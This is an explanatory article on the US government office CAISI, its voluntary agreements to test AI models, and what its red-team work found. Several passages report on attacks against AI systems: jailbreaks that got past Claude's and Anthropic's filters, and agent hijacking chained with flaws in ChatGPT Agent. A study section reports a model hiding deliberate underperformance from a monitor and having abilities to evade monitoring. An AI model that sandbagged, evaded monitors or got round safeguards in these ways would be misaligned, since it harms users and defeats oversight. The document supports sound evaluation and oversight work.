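# CAISI's voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators

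## From the 2024 memoranda to Lutnick's 2025 charge

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests advanced AI models, often before their public release. It gets early access to those models through voluntary agreements with their developers. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. President Joe Biden's administration founded the office as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), following a 2023 executive order. Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into CAISI in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

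OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. The Trump administration took office five months later and dropped much of its predecessor's AI policy, but it had the office continue to work through voluntary agreements.

### A measurement agency that tests AI

NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards, and it has done this work for more than 120 years. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, helps keep official time and maintains a national database of software vulnerabilities. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license a product, keep it off the market or fine its maker. Companies adopt NIST's standards because they find them useful, or because a regulator or large customer writes them into its own rules.

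Such an agency had an obvious problem to work on in AI, since nobody had a settled way to measure what a model can do or how much harm it could help a user cause. Biden's order led to the creation of US AISI to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, traces NIST's evaluation of frontier AI (the most capable models of their time) further back, to the first Trump administration.

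NIST's lack of regulatory power probably helped as well, because it cannot punish a company for what it finds in an unreleased model. But it also cannot demand access to the model, so it has to ask.

### The memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. Such a memorandum sets out in writing how two parties intend to cooperate, usually without legally enforceable duties. Government bodies often sign them, including with each other. The Energy and Commerce departments had completed one on AI safety a week earlier (Morgan Lewis, *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety*, 2024). US AISI also had one with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute).

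*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the two companies' memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements". If that is right, a company that stopped cooperating would break its word and perhaps embarrass itself, but the government could not sue to obtain the model. Such a memorandum can still contain binding clauses, on confidentiality for instance, so one would have to read the documents to be sure.

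Neither document appears to be public, whether through NIST, the companies or a Freedom of Information Act release. Public knowledge of the terms comes from NIST's press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. According to NIST, each memorandum sets up a framework for US AISI to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The parties would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI also planned to work closely with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

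NIST did not explain what makes a model "major", how long before release the testers would get it, or whether they would see a version without its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests). It gave no end date for the agreements and no procedure for leaving them. It did not mention any duty on a company to act on the feedback or to hold back a model during testing.

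Even so, the memoranda went further than the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already made to the Biden administration. Those commitments concerned the companies' own conduct, while the new agreements let the government examine the models itself, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the arrangement in a statement to Dille at the news site MeriTalk because US AISI could "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". That autumn, Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI made US AISI the government's primary point of contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after deployment.

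### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* describes another order that week, which set up a process for undoing what agencies had done under Biden's order. This put US AISI in an awkward position, since NIST had presented the memoranda as building on Biden's order. The administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris early that year. By late May, officials had decided to keep the institute under a new name, though not yet the final one. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that left the office with largely the same responsibilities.

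At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Lutnick argued that people want a place where they can ask whether someone has checked a model and whether it is safe. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "We're not going to regulate it." The formal announcement followed a week later.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) opens with Lutnick's claim that censorship and regulation had long gone on "under the guise of national security" and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of US AISI, because the institute had no power to limit anyone and its two best-known agreements were voluntary. Lutnick promised in the next sentence that commercial AI would remain secure by national security standards. He then made CAISI industry's primary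 government contact for testing and collaborative research, much the same role that Biden's memorandum had given its predecessor, and listed six tasks.

The first is to write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. This is ordinary NIST work. The office was still doing it in November 2026, when it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("Uplift" is the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows, and "SI" is the administration's newer term for AI.)

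The agreements rest on CAISI's task to "establish voluntary agreements with private sector AI developers and evaluators". CAISI is also to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. An evaluator is an organisation that tests models made by others. US AISI had already announced one such agreement in February 2025, a research and development agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. That agreement took more than a year and a half to produce a public result. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The government chose the subject. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as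 potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train their models on the questions.

Lutnick limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations, so it cannot take charge of a test that depends on, for example, secret information about weapons. It can still contribute to such tests, because he also told it to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and the evaluations themselves.

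The other limit is that CAISI should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but it most naturally means dangers that a tester can show in an existing model, such as the ability to break into a computer network or walk a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Harms that are hard to stage in a test, such as a future system escaping its developer's control, fit less well. But "such as" leaves the list open, and CAISI has gone beyond the three fields Lutnick named. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research post about cheating in evaluations of AI agents, a subject that matters to all three fields because a test that a model can cheat on measures very little.

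Two more tasks concern foreign AI. CAISI is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is also to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden means of access or control). CAISI can do much of this without an agreement. When the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, it published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so CAISI could assess it as any other user could. The agreements matter for models that a developer keeps on its own servers, and most of all for unreleased models.

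CAISI's remaining task is to represent US interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. Lutnick closed by confirming that the office would stay within NIST and work with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, a regulator that runs export controls.

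### What changed from 2024

Lutnick kept the testing and joint research with companies, kept participation voluntary, and left CAISI within NIST. He did not cancel or mention the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI later renegotiated both.

NIST's 2024 release repeatedly uses the word "safety", while Lutnick's statement uses it only in the institute's old name and otherwise favors "security". The two words differ partly in scope, since a model that gives bad medical advice is unsafe but hardly a threat to national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, had also talked in 2024 about watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can tell it from real content. Lutnick's six tasks don't include watermarking or anything similar.

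In his charge, Lutnick did not specify access to models before release, which had been the most valuable term in 2024. He also did not repeat the plan to give developers feedback on their models, and he did not mention UK AISI. CAISI could still continue with all three, but a future director could drop them without departing from the charge.

The work on adversaries' systems and the instruction to resist foreign regulation were both new compared with the 2024 release. The international role, which Nextgov called a new focus, was only partly new. US AISI had worked with allied governments from early on, partly to give companies a level playing field across countries. Lutnick shifted the purpose of that work from agreeing on a common approach to testing towards defending American companies against other countries' rules.

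### First reactions and the AI Action Plan

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. He thought the emphasis on vulnerabilities and model evaluation showed that the administration understood that innovation and security go together. He also thought Congress needed to give CAISI enough resources and authority. The office still receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

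Paulo Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School read the same announcement as a change of national priorities. He described two competing visions of AI governance, one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability, the other putting innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. He took the new name as a move from the first vision to the second.

Carson was looking at the office's work and Carvao at its purpose, and the text supports both readings. Carson's held up better for the agreements in the short run, because a developer that had been sending models to US AISI could send them to CAISI on much the same basis. Carvao's worry, which a press release could not resolve, is about what happens when an office with orders to promote American innovation runs a test that goes badly for an American company.

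The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, strengthened the case for continuity. It called on CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, examine adversaries' systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and help other agencies run their own evaluations. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, counts 17 tasks for CAISI in all. The plan assigned work to government bodies but did not oblige developers to hand over models, so CAISI still depended on companies' consent for the central part of its expanded work.

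### The renaming of 2026

The second change of name came out of a dispute over terminology. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order applies SI to whatever US law already defines as AI, although in technical usage superintelligence means an intellect well beyond the human. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

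By the following afternoon, NIST had retitled its general page on AI "Super intelligence". The exact day is unclear, but CAISI most likely became CAISSI between the signing of the order and 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name. Changing only "AI" to "SI" would have produced a Center for SI Standards and Innovation, but the new name also puts "Innovation" before "Standards" and adds "Advancing" in front of both.

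In November 2026 the office's web page still listed Lutnick's six tasks in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" where Lutnick had named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. The list kept the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, as well as the limits to unclassified evaluations and demonstrable risks.

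## What developers hand over and who sees the results

An evaluation begins when a developer offers CAISI a model. The newer agreements appear to be no more public than the 2024 memoranda, so anyone following an evaluation from start to finish has to piece it together from NIST's announcements and system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. The fullest official account is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a five-paragraph release dated 5 May 2026.

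### Handing over the model

The developer gives CAISI access to a model before its public release, after it, or both. NIST still has not published how much notice CAISI gets before a launch. NIST's 2026 announcement dropped the phrase "major new models", so it is unclear whether a developer must offer every important model or may choose which ones to send.

Outside testers usually work through an API, which lets them send prompts and read the answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled what several developers had disclosed about such testing. It lists CAISI among nine outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model and the final candidates for launch. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks,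 and CAISI may have had less, since the figures are not broken down by tester. The outside tests finished only after OpenAI's own staff were already using GPT-5 widely, so "pre-deployment" means before public release, not before the company uses the model itself.

A few weeks is a short time for this kind of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings from UK AISI, which could not complete its tests of whether Astra might evade monitoring while working as an agent. UK AISI also cautioned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. CAISI has not published a comparable account of its own working conditions since it was renamed.

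### Why testers want a model without safeguards

According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. A developer can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, supply a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or do both. OpenAI gave at least one of GPT-5's outside testers a helpful-only or similarly unrestricted version, but it is not clear whether CAISI received one.

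Testers ask for such versions because refusals hide ability. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have guided someone through the process. Unless the tester corrects for it, the refusal counts as a wrong answer and the model looks less capable than it is.

OpenAI's results for Astra indicate how large this effect can be. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat, with an expert benchmark of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and incomplete answer as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%, above the expert benchmark. Astra's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and giving the same questions to a version that will answer them would narrow the range.

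What a model can do without its safeguards matters for national security because they can fail. A user may find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards), or a thief may steal the model's weights and retrain it to stop refusing. The government then has to deal with the abilities the safeguards had blocked.

A helpful-only version differs from the public model in more than its lack of refusals, and it does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a protein, OpenAI's helpful-only model scored 0.35, while Astra itself scored 0.40. Testers therefore want the ordinary version too, and to test safeguards they need a version with those safeguards working. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards in place. It is unknown whether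 CAISI routinely gets the same range of versions.

Removing refusals also does not stop a model from underperforming on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed. Because Astra was following instructions, the result shows that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to. But a tester who sees only final answers would have even less evidence than OpenAI's monitor had, and NIST has not disclosed whether developers let CAISI read their models' reasoning.

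### Other agencies and classified tests

CAISI has measurement specialists, but most of the government's experts on weapons and intelligence threats work elsewhere. To draw on their knowledge, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. NIST says that people from those agencies may take part in the evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. It does not specify whether they can all use the model or whether some only see results.

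The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further than NIST by stating that the testing will be classified. Much of CAISI's work needs no secret information. A classified setting is useful when the test questions themselves would reveal what the government knows, for instance about how a particular weapon works, because officials could not send such questions to a company's ordinary servers.

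For such a test, the model would probably have to run on a system the government has approved for classified information. The developer might install a copy there or provide a secure connection to its own approved servers. NIST has not explained which, although a copy of the weights would be far more valuable than an API account. It is also unclear who runs these tests. Lutnick's charge allows CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations, so presumably another agency leads them.

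### What happens to the findings

Developers receive the findings, at least sometimes early enough to act on them before release. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared their findings with Anthropic before it released the model, NIST reported at the time. In a 2026 announcement, NIST listed "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, so developers decide whether to change their products. In a post about its work with CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic credits government red-teamers (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission) with finding weaknesses, which helped it strengthen its filters.

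The government also receives the results. NIST wants the agreements to give officials a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition, which suggests that findings are shared beyond the technical staff who produce them. NIST has not published rules on how widely they can be shared. A developer might reasonably want to know whether the Pentagon could use a bad result when deciding whose model to buy.

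The largest gap concerns bad test results. NIST has published no definition of a bad score or finding, and no requirement that CAISI retest a model after a fix. As in 2024, it mentioned no duty for the developer to act on a bad result. The agreements may contain such terms, but more likely the two sides discuss the result and the company decides what to do.

### Access after June 2025

Developers kept sending models after US AISI became CAISI. In written answers to Congress after a hearing in late June, Anthropic (2025) described its 2024 memorandum as a continuing agreement with CAISI. CAISI then tested the filters on Claude Opus 4.1 before the model's August release. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, after CAISI had examined its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards.

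The record is less complete for other releases. The Future of Life Institute's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, names UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo Research as testers but not CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI did not test the model, because both named testers were looking for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) and CAISI could have tested for something else. Google reported outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI of Grok 4, but neither identified the testers. The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4.

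At that time Google, xAI and Meta had no announced agreement with CAISI. A developer with an agreement can also leave CAISI out of a system card, since no known term requires it to disclose the testing. System cards can therefore confirm that CAISI tested a model, but CAISI may also have tested models whose cards don't mention it.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering government clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials were also worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities.

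The new agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Lutnick had not mentioned pre-release access in his 2025 charge, so this was the first time CAISI, under its new name, had publicly made such access standard in its agreements.

NIST added that the new agreements "build on previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated", meaning the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson told Axios that those two were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". MeriTalk and Claims Journal (2026) reported the renegotiation correctly, but Nextgov/FCW took the three new agreements to be the renegotiated ones. Some accounts also misdate the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to September 2025, more than a year after the companies signed them.

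NIST said the partnerships were renegotiated to bring them into line with Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but it did not give a date or list the changed terms. In the new release, it wrote about national security, classified testing and international competition rather than safety research, and did not mention UK AISI. Some of that shift may be in presentation only, because the original memoranda could already have allowed classified work.

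CAISI had by then completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The total could include testing before release, assessment after release and "other research", because NIST mentioned all three in the sentence before it gave the figure. NIST did not break the total down by company or say how many evaluations had led a developer to change anything. But since some of the models were unreleased, CAISI did have access that an ordinary customer could not buy.

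No agreement with Meta, or with any developer beyond these five, appears to have become public since.

### Agreements with evaluators

Lutnick told CAISI to make agreements with evaluators as well as developers, but it has made much less progress with evaluators. Only two evaluator agreements appear to be public, and one predates his statement.

The February 2025 agreement with Scale AI later produced the DualChem chemistry questions. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes the company as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. Scale and the institute planned to design tests together, which Scale would run so that smaller developers could have their models tested too. Scale AI argued that the government would otherwise have to build a costly testing operation, which would probably still fall short of demand.

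Under this plan, the developer decides whether to be tested and whether to share the results with the government, so a company could withhold an embarrassing score. DualChem avoided part of this problem because Scale AI published the overall findings. Scale's position is also awkward, because it sells training data to the industry whose products it would assess. The company has since urged the government to choose the most dangerous subjects and commission tests on them from outside evaluators. Scale would profit from this policy, but officials would also gain more say over what gets tested.

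The second agreement, from March 2026, is with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data its owners want to keep private. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research into tests that keep the model, the data or the questions confidential. This matters to CAISI because a developer does not want to give away its model, and a tester does not want the developer to see the questions, since the developer could then train the next model to answer them. OpenMined's tools might let them run a test without either side revealing its secrets. NIST mentioned studying effects on workers' productivity as one possible use, so the research extends beyond weapons and hacking.

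OpenMined is supplying methods rather than testing models for CAISI. Outside groups such as SecureBio test unreleased models for danger through arrangements with the developers. There is no public sign yet of a network of independent evaluators working with CAISI.

### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Trump's new executive order on frontier AI. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources.

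Five weeks later, on 17 July, CAISI published an evaluation anyway, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI had finished the work nine days earlier. It judged the Chinese model to be roughly as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison.

This seems to contradict an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, which said the office was no longer publishing its research. The most likely explanation is that the pause applied only to American models that developers had supplied under the agreements. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 without such an agreement, so it had no confidential information to protect. A report on a Chinese competitor also suited the administration's priorities. Alternatively, officials may have made a single exception,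 or the pause may have become stricter after July. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on the office's NIST page.

The AP's wording is too broad in one respect, because the office issued draft guidance on measuring uplift that same month. But as far as outsiders can see, the office has stopped publishing test results.

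While CAISI is silent, the public depends mostly on what developers choose to publish. For GPT-5, testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release findings, and OpenAI had the final say over the system card's contents. A company can use that power fairly. The Astra card, for example, includes UK AISI's unwelcome finding that the model has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. OpenAI also let outside testers publish without its approval if they tested GPT-5 independently after its release. If CAISI had the same terms, the main obstacle to reports on released models would now be the government's own order rather than the company's confidentiality rules.

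### White House control of the staff

Cairncross may already have been involved in running CAISI when he helped order the pause. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, said that Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, in about April to manage the office jointly with him. The report also described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

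The AP's account four weeks later was more tentative. Two former government officials told the AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could be an early or reduced version of the October plan, and it is unclear whether the three officials have moved. CAISI formally remains part of NIST.

CAISI also lacks a permanent director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days in the job in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

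Some people see an advantage in the new arrangement because closeness to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also get an alarming result to someone with the power to respond. Critics fear that political officials will alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check while the office publishes no results on American models, and a developer that knew of a softened finding would have little reason to complain.

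## What the joint testing found

CAISI used to publish detailed results on American models. In late 2024, when it was still called US AISI, it released two long reports with UK AISI on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For 2025, the main sources are the companies' own posts, which describe security flaws that government testers found and the companies then fixed.

### The 2024 reports

The first report, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release. The second, on OpenAI's o1, came out on 18 December, 13 days after its release. Each institute ran its own tests. Both reports cover biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Claude report also covers safeguards.

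The testers compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison. The Claude scores below come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and the o1 scores come from their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
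|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking challenges (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving an AI model (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

A hacking challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. An apprentice is someone with one to three years of professional experience. In the third test, a score of 0% means no improvement and 100% means matching the best human result.

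Neither model was much better than its rivals. Claude's clearest gain was in general reasoning. o1 stood out only in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no other model had solved, one of them in all ten attempts. Many of the other gaps are too small to mean much. On the apprentice challenges, a set of only 13 or 14 tasks, the upgraded Claude scored 36% in November and 46% in December. The full o1 report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives two scores for o1 on those challenges, 46% in its overview and 36% in its results section.

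The scores may also understate what o1 could do. The early version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

Only US AISI published its biology results. It used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, which PhD-level experts had also answered. Claude did significantly worse than the experts at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading figures. It matched them at reading tables and did slightly better on DNA and protein sequences, where it could use bioinformatics software. US AISI also rewrote some questions without answer choices for o1, and scores generally fell. The multiple-choice format had probably made the models look more knowledgeable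 than they were, although many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one.

These questions concerned ordinary research rather than weapons, and US AISI remained uncertain how o1's scores would translate into real-world risk. For the o1 tests, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped by reading through the hacking attempts, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security supplied biologists and other experts for the biology tests.

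Anthropic's worst results were on safeguards. When US AISI made harmful requests directly, Claude answered unhelpfully 98% of the time. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half of its answers scored four or five out of five for helpfulness. A helpful-only version of Claude graded the answers, since an ordinary model might have refused to grade the most harmful ones.

UK AISI reused an attack it had developed against the previous Claude. Without changes, the attack got the new model to comply with 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first try and 98% within five tries. The full Claude report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), concludes that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. The institutes added that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. They did not report any change Anthropic made in response.

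In both reports, the institutes warned against treating the results as a judgment on whether a model was safe to release. They had tested a few areas for a limited time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost. Ordinary users, with months to experiment, would probably get more out of the models and find new ways around Claude's safeguards.

### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user on a computer, including on websites where the user has logged in (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, 2025). Someone exploiting such flaws would harm the user, whereas a jailbreak lets a user misuse a model.

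CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its team understand how the system worked. The team then attacked the version OpenAI had released to the public and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. At first CAISI thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block them. After further analysis, it found it could get past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker makes an agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

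The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI did not disclose whether anyone else had found the flaws first, although the product had been public for a few weeks at most.

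In OpenAI's account, the testers first dismissed the flaws themselves, then corrected that impression because they kept working on the problem. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* wrongly reports that OpenAI's engineers first dismissed the flaws, which would mean that outsiders had corrected a complacent company.

CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI called the exercise a preliminary step into a new kind of testing, since CAISI's earlier work with the company had mostly measured what its models could do.

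### UK AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI

OpenAI's post also covers a longer project on its safeguards against biological misuse, but UK AISI, not CAISI, did that testing. The testing began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer.

OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, internal policies on biological misuse and unreleased versions of its safeguards. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety-monitor models. The two sides met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change its product, policy enforcement and filter training.

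According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the project. Near the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks (single methods that work on many different harmful requests), but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, and it argued that an ordinary attacker would probably be banned before finding one. This is plausible as long as the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

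### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic had CAISI and UK AISI test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block harmful exchanges. Each organization examined several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after those models were released.

Anthropic reports that some attacks misled its filters, while others disguised harmful material so that the filters did not recognise it. The most consequential finding was a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's standard detection methods. Anthropic decided to restructure its safeguards rather than block only that attack, because the same underlying weakness would have allowed similar ones.

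The testers also built software that automatically improved attacks. Shortly before Anthropic published its account in September 2025, the software turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic wrote that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, so it had probably not fully fixed the problem by then.

Anthropic does not say which institute made which discovery. CAISI took part in the testing, but the public evidence does not show whether CAISI, UK AISI, or the two together found the jailbreak that led to the restructuring.

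### How strong the evidence is

CAISI's account adds almost nothing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a 25 September release of three short paragraphs, refers readers to the companies' posts. It credits CAISI's research and evaluations, "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", with concrete security improvements at both companies. This could easily mislead readers into thinking that CAISI had tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards.

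UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is just as brief, but it confirms that both companies gave in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details.

CAISI was sometimes much more forthcoming about companies with which it had no agreement. After CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, and that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to agent hijacking.

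The evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic comes mainly from the companies' own accounts of their products. They chose which flaws to disclose, and each had an interest in showing that it responds well to criticism. Neither published a list of unresolved problems or enough data for an outsider to measure the improvement.

Still, a company has little reason to invent a flaw that could have let a stranger impersonate its customers. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent testing is more convincing than Anthropic's account because OpenAI gives the number of vulnerabilities, the attack's success rate and the time it took to fix them. Anthropic gives no comparable figures, but rebuilding a safeguard system is a substantial response. CAISI and UK AISI also directed readers to both posts, which they would probably not have done if they thought the accounts were wrong.

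These fixes closed specific vulnerabilities but did not make the models secure against misuse. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarized two years of its testing. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), safeguards had improved, with large differences between companies, but every system UK AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

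### Why both companies favour sustained access

OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded from this work that testing benefits from ongoing collaboration. OpenAI wrote that such collaboration can go deeper and yield more than one-off evaluations before release. Anthropic also saw value in single evaluations, but argued that testers need time to learn a system well enough to find its more complex weaknesses. Anthropic was in daily contact with the government teams at critical points.

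Anthropic also stressed how much access it gave the testers. They had models with no safeguards, full safeguards and levels in between, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. They had documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses the company already knew about. They could also see the scores the filters assigned to each attempt, so they knew whether they were getting closer to a successful attack.

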